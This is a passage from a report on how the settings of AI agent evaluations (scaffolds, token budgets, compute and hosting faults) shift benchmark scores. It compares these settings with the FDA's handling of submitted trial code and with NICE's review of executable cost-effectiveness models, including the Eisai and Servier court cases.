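The 28-point gap is uncertain for two reasons. First, the simple scaffold came with a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so some of the gap may be due to the tools. Second, a software defect made some runs crash, mainly for Anthropic's models in the more elaborate scaffolds. The 28-point figure excludes those runs, and counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14. As with the 30 unreadable answers, the result depends on how failed runs are scored, even in a careful study. Starace reported both figures and released the code, so readers can see the choice.

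Evidence from coding tests is mixed. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) kept the model the same and changed the scaffold, the software around it. The share of tasks solved differed by only 0 to 8 points, and only the largest difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. But the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. In a test with a tight token limit, that could easily change the score, so it is risky to judge the scaffold and the limit separately.

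The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results that suggest the choice of scaffold affects scores less for newer models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of coding problems depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 solved between 73.2% and 77.6%. Additional tools may explain some of the older model's variation, since it solved 33.6% in a scaffold called SWE-agent and 49% in a version with more tools. But the gap between scaffolds may have narrowed partly because the test had become too easy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that on the harder SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Anthropic's own product, Claude Code.

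How much the scaffold changes the ranking of models depends heavily on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently different scaffolds ranked the same models, on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency. Consistency was 0.85 on a benchmark for reproducing scientific papers' results and 0.15 on one for using websites. The website estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58, but even 0.58 is well below perfect consistency.

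#### How long the agent may work

The token budget is probably the setting that matters most for a claim about dangerous capabilities. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with budgets from small to very large. AISI measured hacking ability by the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes with 80% reliability. For the best models, this rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget per task went from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. About 8% of AISI's short hacking exercises were solved only when a model had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed a longer simulated attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with less than 30 million.

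Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and in hacking these are often the most worrying ones. Newer models also make better use of a large budget, so a limit that was ample two years ago may now hide much of their ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on work with the security company Irregular, had already warned evaluators to use large budgets for recent models.

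More computation does not improve scores on every test. On a health benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, and AISI suggests that the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work. The test method also matters. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that agents could submit up to 999 answers per task and that software replaced earlier parts of a long run with summaries. Repeated attempts are realistic for a hacker who can see whether a break-in has worked, but they would make less sense in a test of whether a model gives sound medical advice the first time someone asks.

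#### The machines underneath

The computing resources available to an agent that writes and runs programs can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment with the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six different limits on computing resources. It used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which agents work at a command line. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than when it was strictly capped at the benchmark's recommended resources.

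The experiment separates two effects of extra memory. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes from short spikes in use, and the score hardly changed. Beyond that, the agent began to solve tasks in ways that had been impossible before, for example by installing large software libraries, which changed what the test measured. In a second experiment, on SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.54 points, so the effect depends on how demanding the tasks are.

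Time limits have a similar effect. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that removing the limits on time and memory in Terminal-Bench 2 raised scores by 5 to 10 points. Most of the gain came from a few tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. Slow responses from the company hosting the model and retries after errors also count toward the time limit, so a busy server can make a model look less capable.

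The connection to the model can go wrong in other ways. Epoch AI found hosting companies that returned empty or truncated responses, or that allowed shorter answers than they advertised. In one case, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached the host, so low, medium and high effort all gave the same performance. Epoch AI considers the choice of host the biggest source of variation for open models. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers avoids some of these problems, but a regulator that repeats the test through an outside provider might not.

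### What a written description could reveal

These differences come from random noise, faults and choices, which call for different responses. Random noise is the variation that remains when nobody changes anything. A fault is a mistake the developer would correct if it noticed. A choice is a setting, such as a token budget or a scaffold, that the developer would defend, though a reasonable colleague might have chosen differently.

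*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents to measure how much scores vary between runs. The score for the same model and scaffold could differ by 2.2 to 6 points depending on which run was picked. The variation was no smaller at temperature zero, and sometimes it was larger. Scores on small tests are noisier still. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that one change of scaffold moved GPT-4o's result by 27 points on a customer-service test. That test had only 15 tasks, so the change was four tasks, and the noise in a single run was about two. Repeated runs and error bars are needed to tell how much of such a change is real.

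A written description can show how noisy a score is fairly well if the developer ran the test several times and reports the spread. It is much worse at revealing faults, because the person writing it doesn't know about them. It can include the developer's choices but usually can't show how much they affected the score.

| What differed | Largest effect reported | Cause | What a good description would show |
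|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from the run (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 6 points | Noise | The number of runs and their spread |
| Line break as stop sequence (Berriche and colleagues) | 85.9 points, for one model | Fault | The setting, though few readers would foresee the result |
| Answer limit below the host's minimum (Berriche and colleagues) | 81.1 points, for one model | Fault | The limit, but not that every request failed |
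| Treatment of unreadable answers (Berriche and colleagues) | 99.8 points, for one model | Choice, often made by default | The rule and the number of such answers |
| Multiple-choice or open questions (Gringras) | 19.6 points | Choice | The format, but not its effect |
| Scaffold (Starace) | 28 points, or 14 if crashes count as failures | Choice, mixed with a fault | The scaffold and the number of crashes |
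| Token budget (AISI) | From 2 to 14 hours of human work | Choice | The budget, but not whether the score was still rising |
| Computing resources (Anthropic) | 6 points | Fault at first, then choice | The limits, though seldom how the software enforces them |

A thorough description is still useful without the code. A specialist who knew of AISI's results would question a hacking test with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Epoch AI mentions that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in a coding benchmark for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. A reader can then work out that the missing 23 problems could change the score by at most 4.6 points. The developer can also save the regulator some work by reporting results at several budgets, or with several scaffolds, alongside the result it relies on.

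The description of these choices should also include the purpose of the test. The International Network's guide distinguishes comparing models from finding the limits of one model. It recommends the same marking for both, but testers may need to adapt the prompts and settings to a model to find its limits. The guide recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect. A low score from a standard scaffold may be a fair basis for ranking models but poor evidence that a model cannot help a hacker. The guide mainly covers tests without agents, but the distinction seems at least as important for agents because they have many more settings to adapt.

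In practice, descriptions fall well short of this. Berriche and colleagues checked nine settings in each of eight benchmarks, 72 in all. The documentation left 36 undefined. For another eight, the documentation and the released material disagreed or did not form one working procedure. Only 28 were both specified and matched by the code. These were public benchmarks meant for other people to use, so there is little reason to expect internal tests to be better documented.

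Contradictions between a paper and its code are more troublesome than gaps, because a regulator can notice a missing setting and ask about it but can't tell from the paper alone that a stated setting is wrong. CyberMetric's paper gives precise sampling settings, but its code leaves them unset, so the program uses the host's defaults. Someone has to read the code to discover this, and run the models both ways to learn that the difference matters a great deal for one of the ten models and hardly at all for most of the others.

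## What drug regulators do with submitted data and programs

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its trial data patient by patient, along with the programs that turned the data into the main results. FDA reviewers can therefore compare a written description with the code. But the FDA does not ask that the programs run on its own computers, so its practice is a strong precedent for requiring data and readable code, and a weaker one for requiring code that runs.

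### From a patient's visit to a printed number

Companies send most submissions to FDA's main drug centre in a fixed folder structure called the electronic Common Technical Document (eCTD). According to FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026), the centre received 429,879 submissions of all kinds in the year to September 2025, and 84% of them used this structure.

FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2025) describes the files that a submission should contain for a clinical trial. The collected data go into tables that follow the Study Data Tabulation Model (SDTM), which standardizes each table's contents and column names. Datasets rearranged for statistical analysis follow a companion standard, the Analysis Data Model (ADaM). A file called define.xml explains every column. The company also includes its programs and a PDF called the analysis data reviewer's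 guide (ADRG), which gives reviewers one place to start.

The R Consortium, a nonprofit that supports the programming language R, has published a complete example package with simulated data based on an Alzheimer's trial. Its main efficacy table reports results from a test of memory and thinking on which a higher score is worse. Each score from a clinic visit is a row in the SDTM table for questionnaires, with the patient's identifier and the date. A program called `adadas.R` reads those rows, calculates how much each patient's score has changed since the start, and writes an ADaM dataset. Another program, `tlf-primary.R`, fits the statistical model to that dataset and prints the efficacy table. A reviewer who doubts a number in that table can trace it back through both programs to individual patients.

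Some of those steps involve choices. Suppose 100 patients took the drug. Eighty finished the trial and improved by an average of 3 points, while 20 left early, when they averaged 2 points worse than at the start. If the program uses each dropout's last score as the final one, the average improvement is (80 × 3 − 20 × 2) / 100, or 2 points. If it leaves the dropouts out, the improvement is 3 points. AI evaluations involve a similar choice about what to do with a model's unreadable answers. FDA asks companies to explain how they fill in missing data, but a reviewer who has the data and the code can also calculate the result under the other method.

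The submitted programs usually trace results back only as far as the SDTM tables. *Submitting Software Programs to the Regulatory Agencies*, from the trial statistics company Cytel, explains that FDA treats these tables as the source data. A company that converted older records into SDTM need not send the conversion programs unless a reviewer asks. FDA relies on site inspections to check that the tables match what happened in the clinic, and it uses the submitted data on protocol violations to help choose which sites to inspect.

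### Whether the programs have to run

In the December 2025 edition of its guide, FDA asks for the source code behind the analysis datasets, the tables and figures for the primary and secondary efficacy results, and any other results in the clinical-studies section of the drug's label. The code should arrive as plain text, and the Analysis Data Reviewer's Guide (ADRG) should name the software, its version and the operating system. FDA does not ask that the code run at the agency. It also does not routinely ask for the programs that produce safety tables, which makes its policy harder to cite as a model for AI safety tests, although reviewers do get the safety data.

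FDA tells companies not to send Windows executable files, such as those ending in .exe. This restriction doesn't prevent a reviewer from running R code, because an R program is a text file that the R software runs.

All of this is a recommendation, and a company may meet the legal requirements in another way. However, FDA requires many applications to follow its data standards, and it can reject a submission on technical grounds if a required dataset or a define.xml file is missing. The rejection criteria that FDA has presented to companies cover datasets, their descriptions and their file labels, so a program that crashes would not lead to rejection under them.

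In the July 2020 edition of its guide, FDA said it wanted the programs mainly to understand how companies had created the variables and "to confirm the analysis algorithms and results". A reviewer could confirm a result by running the company's program, or by reading it and writing a new one. By October 2022, FDA had dropped this explanation, replaced "software programs" with "source code" and added a request for the operating system. The operating system is mainly useful to someone who wants to run the code, but the request is weak evidence that FDA changed its policy. The wording was the same in December 2025. FDA revises the guide often and issued its latest edition in June 2026.

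Regulators in Japan and China have been more explicit. Cytel quotes Japan's regulator as saying companies need not submit programs in a form it can run directly. China's regulator wants code that is "readable (with comments), understandable, executable" and doesn't call outside programs. China is therefore the better precedent for a runnable submission, at least on paper.

Cytel also concludes that FDA has no plans to reuse companies' original code. That goes further than FDA's own wording and doesn't quite fit with what reviewers have reported. In slides from December 2023, FDA staff mentioned a few real applications that mixed R with SAS, the commercial software most companies had used until then. The staff said they had some trouble replicating the companies' computing environments, which would be unlikely to come up if they had only read the code.

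Still, the data seem to matter more to reviewers than the programs do. Eric Nantz of the drug company Eli Lilly recorded a discussion between FDA reviewers and industry programmers in *Minutes 2025-12-05* (2025). He reports that reviewers treat the submitted datasets as the "source of truth" for any programs they write to evaluate a company's results. A reviewer who works this way would not repeat a mistake in the company's code, and doesn't need that code to be runnable. The equivalent for an AI evaluation would be a complete set of logs and a grader that the regulator wrote itself.

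### What happened when FDA staff ran the code

The best public evidence on running other people's code comes from an R Consortium working group that includes FDA staff and more than ten drug companies. R is a free programming language whose users depend on thousands of add-on packages. These packages change often, so a program that works on one computer may fail on another. The group has been sending FDA test submissions, called pilots, to find out what goes wrong. Under the principles in R Consortium's *Background*, every pilot uses simulated data, all materials are public, and FDA staff try to reproduce the results.

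| Pilot | What the group sent | First submission | FDA's final letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Programs for four tables and figures | November 2021 | March 2022 |
| 2 | The same results in an interactive application | November 2022 | September 2023 |
| 3 | Programs for the tables and figures and for the analysis datasets beneath them | August 2023 | August 2024 |
| 4 | Pilot 2's application, repackaged to need less setting up | September 2024 | May 2026 |
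| 5 | Programs and data, with the data in a newer file format | Autumn 2025 | Not yet issued in May 2026 |

FDA replied to the Pilot 1 submission after 11 days with two minor findings and some advice, and the group sent a corrected submission in February 2022. According to the R Consortium, FDA staff then installed the necessary R packages, including a private one the group had written, reran the programs and got the same results. They also wrote their own R programs to evaluate the results. FDA's review covered both kinds of check, but only for four short programs.

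In Pilot 3 the reviewers had to build the analysis datasets before they could produce the tables. FDA staff reported that they had to change some file names and paths, partly because Linux and Windows handle these differently, and choose different options in renv, a tool that records which version of each R package a project uses and reinstalls those versions elsewhere. By January 2024 they had reproduced all four of Pilot 1's analyses from the new datasets. According to the R Consortium, they also noticed that the submission lacked a statistical analysis plan, in which a company sets out its analysis in advance. Without one, a reviewer can confirm that the code produces the reported number but not that the company had planned to calculate it that way.

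The group resubmitted in April 2024, and FDA sent its final letter that August. *News from R Submissions Working Group* (Leng and Laxamana, 2024), written by two members of the group, sorts FDA's comments on the first three pilots into themes. Reviewers wanted a clearer account of the computing environment, the packages that the code depends on and the warnings it normally produces. Without knowing which warnings are normal, someone running unfamiliar code can't tell whether a warning matters. Other comments concerned explaining the data rules and methods, and guarding against p-hacking, which means trying many analyses and reporting the one that looks best.

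#### Containers and browsers

The group designed Pilot 4 to remove most of the setup, and packaged the application in two versions. One used a container, which bundles a program with nearly all the software it needs, and reviewers ran it with a common tool, Docker. The other used WebAssembly, which lets a program run inside a web browser. R Consortium's *R Submissions Working Group* (2026) recounts that the group had expected FDA to find the container easier, but reviewers preferred the browser version because they already had browsers.

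Reviewers tried the application in about 15 computing environments. The browser version generally worked well. The container ran into a handful of problems, which the reviewers solved with the help of the group's learning guide. Then a change in FDA's security policy caused a problem that editing the package could not fix. Nantz records that FDA no longer allowed reviewers to install Windows Subsystem for Linux, a component that Docker depends on when it runs on a Windows computer.

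FDA concluded in a May 2026 letter, summarised in R Consortium's *Beyond Feasibility* (2026), that containers still needed manual configuration and might not yet be robust enough for regulatory submissions. It also mentioned licensing limits on Docker and builds that performed inconsistently. The browser version had no major faults, but reviewers still had to restore the R packages with renv and start a small web server. With both methods, reviewers had to rebuild at least part of the applicant's environment.

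#### A version number that stopped an installation

Pilot 5 tested whether the Dataset-JSON format could replace the old format for data files, but much of the trouble came from the R software. The ADRG specified R 4.4.3, the newest version when the group wrote the code, but most reviewers' computers at FDA had an older version. One reviewer, Hye Soo Cho, tried a separate workstation with R 4.5.0, and the installation failed on a package called mgcv. Nantz explains that the computer had to build mgcv from source code, and the ADRG had pointed to build tools that worked only with the R 4.4 series. The solution was to install the matching tools, and the group agreed to add instructions for finding them.

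The FDA reviewers also questioned a step that converted the JSON files into R's own format before analysis. Companies often do this for convenience, and the programmers had thought it harmless, but the reviewers would have had to check that the converted copies gave the same results as the originals. The group removed the step and resubmitted in January 2026.

In March, the working group discussed errors in compiling another piece of software, the curl library, according to the R Consortium. By April, Cho had installed everything under R 4.4.3. She then found discrepancies when she compared the JSON files with the old format, and asked for sample code for reading them (R Consortium, *Minutes 2026-04-03*, 2026). In May, the group was revising the ADRG again before another official submission (Nantz, *Minutes 2026-05-01*, 2026).

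Two more pilots began in January 2026. Pilot 6 will produce a larger set of programs but won't go to FDA, and Pilot 7 will simulate more realistic trial data for later tests.

The pilots ran under nearly ideal conditions. The packages were small, the data wasn't confidential, and the programmers met the reviewers every month and wanted them to succeed. A real applicant's code would be longer, and the applicant might be less eager to help. But the dates in the table overstate the work, because the pilots were side projects and much of the time between letters was probably spent waiting. FDA staff got the code running in Pilots 1 to 4, and most of the reported obstacles involved software versions, file paths and permissions, which a careful applicant can partly prevent.

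### How far the comparison with AI goes

A trial's data are fixed by the time FDA receives them. Running the same program on the same data with the same software should therefore produce the same number every time, even in an analysis that uses random numbers, as long as the programmer fixes the starting seed. If a reviewer gets a different number, there is a cause to find, which may only be a different software version.

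Re-scoring an AI evaluation is very similar, with the stored outputs in place of the SDTM tables and the grader and averaging code in place of the analysis programs. A reviewer using FDA's methods could have caught the full-stop fault in the invented hacking test. FDA requires all the patient-level data, which is far more demanding than the EU Code's minimum of a few random samples.

FDA has no real counterpart to re-generation. It can't bring back the 20 patients who left the invented drug trial early, but an AI regulator with the right model snapshot can rerun the hacking tasks that the cap cut short, so it could learn more from a working package than FDA can. Rerun results vary by chance, however, and FDA's experience offers little help in allowing for that. The AI regulator would need to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure to reproduce.

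Drug reviewers also have some influence over a study before the data exist. The FDA encourages companies to discuss the key data for a future application as early as the meeting before they first ask to test a drug in people, and to send a plan for standardising those data. AI developers likewise choose prompts and token budgets before an evaluation produces outputs. A regulator that first learns of these choices when the model goes on sale has missed the easiest time to object to them.

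#### Formats and people

The agreed formats took years to develop. FDA published the first edition of its technical guide in January 2014. That December, according to Cytel's *New FDA Data Submission Requirements and Substantial Changes* (2024), it gave companies two years' notice that the data standards would become compulsory for new studies. By the end of 2023 it had issued about 30 more versions of the guide. Companies can send FDA a sample dataset before the real application. FDA generally replies within 30 days with a list of formatting errors, but it does not review the science at this stage.

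A widely used format is hard to replace. FDA still receives datasets in a version of the SAS format that limits column names to eight characters. In 2025 it tested Dataset-JSON on five clinical and three nonclinical studies, separately from Pilot 5. FDA concluded that the new format wasn't superior to its existing processes and that adopting it too soon could make reviewers less productive. That position is sensible for an agency with so many submissions, but it would suit AI evaluations less well, because a format designed around today's agents could be out of date before a two-year notice period ended.

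An AI regulator might not need such a rigid system. So few companies build the most advanced models that the AI Office could settle the details with each one, much as the working group did with FDA. It would need experienced staff to do this. Hye Soo Cho and her colleague Paul Schuette worked on the pilots from the first one in 2021 and were still attending the group's meetings in 2026, so they knew what tended to break. A new office would have to compete with AI companies to hire and keep people with such skills.

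An AI regulator would also need computers that can run the packages. Agent tests often use containers, both to reproduce the software and to keep the agent away from other systems. A regulator with FDA's present rules for reviewers' laptops could be unable to open a working package. FDA has also become warier of downloading open-source software since attackers slipped malicious packages into public collections, and a harness for testing hacking skills would worry a security department more than a program that prints tables. A regulator should therefore test a sample package on its own machines before it makes submission compulsory.

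The pilots tested whether FDA could reproduce a result. None was designed to test how the result would change if a reviewer changed an assumption. Health-economic reviewers, who receive working models of a drug's costs and benefits, have more experience with this kind of testing.

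## What health-economic reviewers do with executable models

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on whether new treatments are worth their price. Drug companies send NICE a working computer model of a product's costs and benefits, and university researchers change the model's assumptions to see whether the product still looks worth buying. This review is probably the closest existing example of the variation tests that an AI regulator might run.

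### How NICE judges value for money

NICE measures health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in a state the public rates half as good counts as 0.5. To judge a new treatment, economists compare it with current care and divide the extra cost by the extra QALYs. The result is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER).

Suppose a one-off treatment costs £12,000 more than current care and gives the average patient 0.5 extra QALYs. Its ICER is £12,000 / 0.5, or £24,000 per QALY. NICE's standard threshold is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY (it was £20,000 to £30,000 until 1 April 2026), so this treatment looks like good value. *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* points out that committees have some discretion within and beyond the range. For very rare diseases, NICE accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

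The 0.5 is the weak part of the calculation. Say the trial lasted two years and patients gained 0.1 QALYs in each. Nobody has followed them for longer, so the company has to assume how long the benefit lasts, and it assumes five years. If the benefit lasts only three years, the same trial data give a gain of 0.3 QALYs and an ICER of £40,000, which is above the range. If it ends with the trial, the ICER is £60,000.

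A cost-effectiveness model is a program that does this calculation with many more parts. It typically simulates patients moving through the stages of a disease, with and without the treatment, and adds up their costs and QALYs. Reviewers who have the working model can change "five years" to "three" and read off the new ICER. They can also work out how long the benefit has to last for the ICER to stay under £35,000, which in this example is about three years and five months. Doctors can then say whether they find that plausible.

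Scenario tests are a normal part of reviewing these models. NICE's *Economic evaluation*, a consultation draft of a chapter in its manual, calls for several scenarios when a model extrapolates beyond the trial data, including one that assumes no further benefit once treatment stops and others that are more optimistic.

### What companies send and what reviewers change

NICE last updated the 2022 manual governing these submissions in March 2026. According to Dark Peak Analytics' *HTA acceptance living document*, which tracks the software that health agencies accept, NICE must have access to the programming code of a fully executable model. This goes further than the FDA, which wants to read a company's programs but doesn't ask that they run. NICE has no rules on how companies should structure their code, and in April 2025 it confirmed that it had accepted models written in R.

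Finland's Pharmaceuticals Pricing Board has stricter rules on access to models. Reviewers must be able to see and edit the formulas and starting data and to add new scenarios easily, and the company may not lock the model with a password. These conditions would suit AI evaluations well, since a harness can run perfectly and still be very hard for an outsider to alter.

NICE passes each submission to an independent academic team, now called an external assessment group and formerly an evidence review group. In *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, Carroll, Kaltenthaler, Hill-McManus and colleagues (2017) examined what these teams did with the companies' models in 100 appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them, the team changed something and calculated at least one new incremental cost-effectiveness ratio. Reports had a median of seven new analyses and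 a maximum of 29.

Carroll and colleagues sorted the changes into four kinds. In 35% of the reports, the review team fixed a clear error. In 18%, it corrected a departure from NICE's standard methods or from good practice, such as leaving out a relevant rival treatment. In 89%, it tried an alternative to a debatable assumption made by the company. In 48%, it produced its own preferred version of the main result.

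One company valued life in a first remission from cancer at 0.88 and in a second at 0.79. The reviewers saw no reason for a difference, since the patients were in remission both times. Removing the difference cut the QALY gain by more than 10% and raised the ICER by about 11%. In another case, the company assumed that patients on a rival drug would have their hearts monitored more often than patients on its own drug. When the reviewers assumed equal monitoring, the ICER rose to £50,816 per QALY.

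Neither company had made a programming error, and rerunning either model would only have reproduced the company's figure. The 89% is the best evidence so far that a working package is mainly useful for testing how different choices change a result, because reviewers found far more debatable choices than errors.

The changes also affected decisions. The reviewers' analyses clearly influenced the recommendation in 72% of the committees' consultation documents and 47% of their final ones. Carroll and colleagues counted only explicit citations of an analysis and left out work done between the two documents, so the second figure is probably too low. More recently, *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), from the drug industry's trade association, ABPI, found that the ICER the committee used was closer to the assessment group's in 70% of topics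 in 2024–25, up from 55% the year before. That shows that the committees take the altered models seriously, but not that the reviewers were right. A company may well feel that it has lost an argument over judgement to people with no better data.

### How many errors reviewers find

Three studies have counted technical errors in companies' models, and their totals differ mainly because they counted different things.

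| Study | Appraisals | What counted | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeva and colleagues | 41, all from 2017 | Any error reported in NICE's published documents | 95% |
| Radeva and colleagues | The same 41 | Errors important enough for the final document | 20% |
| Trueman and Livings | 102, up to 2013 | Errors found by reviewers and noted at committee level | 38% |
| Carroll and colleagues | 93, from 2009 to 2014 | Errors that reviewers fixed and that gave a new ICER | 35% |

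*Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) found only two appraisals without a reported error. Nineteen had one to four errors, sixteen had five to nine, and four had more than ten. Errors in copying figures and errors in logic each made up 29% of the total, and errors in calculation made up 25%. *Technical errors in cost effectiveness models* (Trueman and Livings, 2013) counted 47 errors across 39 appraisals.

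Every company in the 2017 group had validated its model in at least one way before submitting it, and knew that a team of specialists would examine it in detail. Even so, 95% of them submitted models with errors. AI developers' internal checks are therefore unlikely to catch every error in a harness that no outsider will inspect.

Most of the errors seem to have mattered little, however. In the eight appraisals where an error reached the final document, NICE recommended the medicine anyway. The reviewers arguably spent a lot of effort on mistakes that changed no outcome, but nobody could have known which mistakes were harmless without correcting them and rerunning the model.

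### Eisai v NICE

Sometimes NICE relies on a model that academics have built for it, and the company wants to inspect the model. The most important legal case about executable models began this way.

Eisai sells donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, under the name Aricept. NICE had recommended donepezil and two similar drugs for mild to moderately severe disease. After a new appraisal, it withdrew the recommendation for mild disease because the benefit was too small for the cost. The Southampton Health Technology Assessments Centre, a university group, built the model that produced NICE's figures, and NICE's staff then modified it at the committee's request.

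NICE gave the companies and patient groups it was consulting a read-only copy of the model. They could see the formulas and the data but could not change a number and recalculate. Eisai asked for the fully executable version, NICE refused, and Eisai went to court. It lost on this point in the High Court in 2007 and appealed.

Casemine's summary of *Eisai Ltd v. NICE* sets out both sides' arguments. Eisai argued that it couldn't check the model's accuracy or find out how far the result depended on particular assumptions. It also pointed out that companies that submitted models disclosed them in executable form. NICE replied that the read-only copy was enough for intelligent comment and that checking the model's quality was NICE's job. It also said that it owed the university a duty of confidentiality, that only Eisai had asked for the executable model, and that releasing it would add two to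 three months to the appraisal because people would send in their own versions for staff to work through.

The Court of Appeal ruled for Eisai on 1 May 2008, in *Eisai Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence*. Lord Justice Richards accepted that NICE already disclosed a remarkable amount. He thought this helped Eisai's case as much as NICE's, because it showed how important the exercise was and made NICE's one refusal, to release a working copy of the model, stand out. The model was central to NICE's decision, and companies without a working copy were "at a significant disadvantage in challenging the reliability of the model".

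The confidentiality argument failed on the facts. The health secretary had commissioned and paid for the model for this purpose, and the contract did not expressly require that it be kept secret. The read-only copy already contained all the relevant information, so the working version seemed unlikely to reveal any secret. NICE had also never pressed the university for permission to release it.

The judge was willing to assume that releasing the model would add two to three months. He weighed that against the long time the appraisal had already taken, and said courts should be very reluctant to let administrative considerations of this kind override fairness.

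The court left the guidance in place but, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*, ordered NICE to give the working model to everyone it had consulted and allow them 42 days to comment. It also refused NICE permission to appeal to the House of Lords, then the highest court, and the Lords refused too when NICE asked them directly. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that NICE then accepted that it must release executable models on request.

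#### Which way the duty ran

In this case, the court made a public body disclose its model to a company. Companies' duty to file working models with regulators comes from NICE's own rules, not from the ruling.

The case supports two narrower points. Three appeal judges accepted that someone who can read every formula in a model may still be unable to test it properly, which is the main argument for a runnable package over a written description. Fairness may also entitle a company to run a model that a regulator uses against it. Suppose the AI Office raised the cap in the invented hacking test, got 33% and told the developer that its AI model was over the threshold. The developer would have good reason to ask for the altered harness and the new logs. An English judgment does not bind the AI Office, but the developer's lawyers would surely make the same argument.

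### What the working model revealed

NICE released four versions of the Alzheimer's model, and five organisations commented, including Eisai and the Alzheimer's Society. NICE then asked its Decision Support Unit, a team at the University of Sheffield, whether the comments cast doubt on the model. Longworth and Wailoo (2009), in *Donepezil, Rivastigmine, Galantamine and Memantine for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*, agreed with four corrections.

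- The model treated a rate as a probability. A rate of 0.1 a year gives a 9.5% chance of the event within a year, because 1 − e<sup>−0.1</sup> is 0.095, but the model would have used 10%.
- It drew patients' ages and other characteristics at random, as if these were unknown. Doctors know how old a patient is, so the model should have given separate results by age.
- It discounted future costs and benefits from the wrong dates.
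- It gave treated patients an extra benefit for staying out of full-time care, but calculated this from the number of untreated patients who had done so.

For donepezil in mild disease, the first correction alone lowered the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) only from £63,749 to £63,164. The third and fourth corrections each lowered it by about £3,000. Separating patients by age made the largest difference.

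| Cost per QALY | As released | Age 64 | Age 70 | Age 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donepezil, mild disease | £63,749 | £77,464 | £67,408 | £51,660 |
| Donepezil, moderate disease | £31,550 | £36,334 | £41,041 | £28,561 |
| Galantamine, mild disease | £59,108 | £71,404 | £63,916 | £48,574 |

Longworth and Wailoo concluded that the corrections did not undermine the guidance Eisai was challenging, because all the figures for mild disease stayed far above the £30,000 limit then in use. The effect on moderate disease, for which NICE had recommended the drugs, was less clear. The corrected ICER was below £30,000 for the oldest patients and well above it for the others. Correcting the model that Eisai had gone to court to obtain made its drug look worse for some of the patients who could already get it.

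The comments also showed that the model did not match its documentation. According to a footnote in a technical report, all the analyses assumed that 30% of patients had behavioural symptoms and that the drugs reduced these by 20%. The mild-disease model that NICE sent out used 10% and zero. With the documented values, the corrected ICER for 74-year-olds fell from £51,660 to £45,973. Berriche and colleagues found the same kind of contradiction between the papers and the code of cybersecurity benchmarks.

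A careful reader might have spotted some of these faults in the read-only copy, since the formulas were visible. But they could not have told from reading alone that one fault changed the estimate by £600 per QALY and another by many thousands.

The Sheffield team only had to check that the model did what the committee believed it did. The team did not judge assumptions that the committee had known about and accepted, so it did not address critics' objections to them. Those objections had to wait for the next review of the same drugs, which used a new model by another university group. That group found a mistake in its own work while responding to comments. PenTAG's *Alzheimer's disease donepezil, galantamine, rivastigmine and memantine review* reports that, after the correction, the cost-effectiveness of all the drugs "improves substantially". NICE now recommends donepezil, galantamine or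 rivastigmine for mild to moderate disease, though it is hard to say how much of the change is due to that correction.

### When the model contains somebody else's secret

A year after the Eisai ruling, NICE was back in court over its refusal to release a model, even in read-only form. Servier, a French drug company, sold an osteoporosis treatment that NICE had recommended only for a limited group of patients. The model behind that decision used Professor John Kanis's unpublished equations for predicting fractures, which he had supplied on condition that they stay secret. Hiding the equations in the spreadsheet would not have worked, because an expert could have reconstructed them from the results in other cells. Even NICE's committee members had never seen the model.

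In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), Mr Justice Holman of the High Court rejected Servier's argument that NICE must always disclose its model. He thought NICE could not break a promise of confidentiality, and that some evidence may be so important that NICE has to accept it in confidence. But he said NICE should normally disclose the working model and its data, and should rarely promise confidentiality. When it does, it must make the promise as narrow as possible and keep taking all reasonable steps to get permission to disclose.

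NICE had failed to take those steps. Kanis had offered in principle to make his equations available and had asked to meet NICE's chief executive to discuss terms, but the chief executive sent letters instead of meeting him. The judge thought NICE had made only a token effort. It could, for example, have proposed that named people at each organisation sign confidentiality undertakings. Kanis told the court he was willing to disclose the equations to a limited number of people on such terms.

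An AI regulator could face the same conflict if it judged a developer's model using secret test questions from an outside laboratory. The developer would want to see how the test worked, and the laboratory would want to keep the questions out of future training data. Under Holman's approach, the regulator could accept the questions in confidence but would have to keep looking for a way to let the developer check the test.

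### The lecanemab appeal

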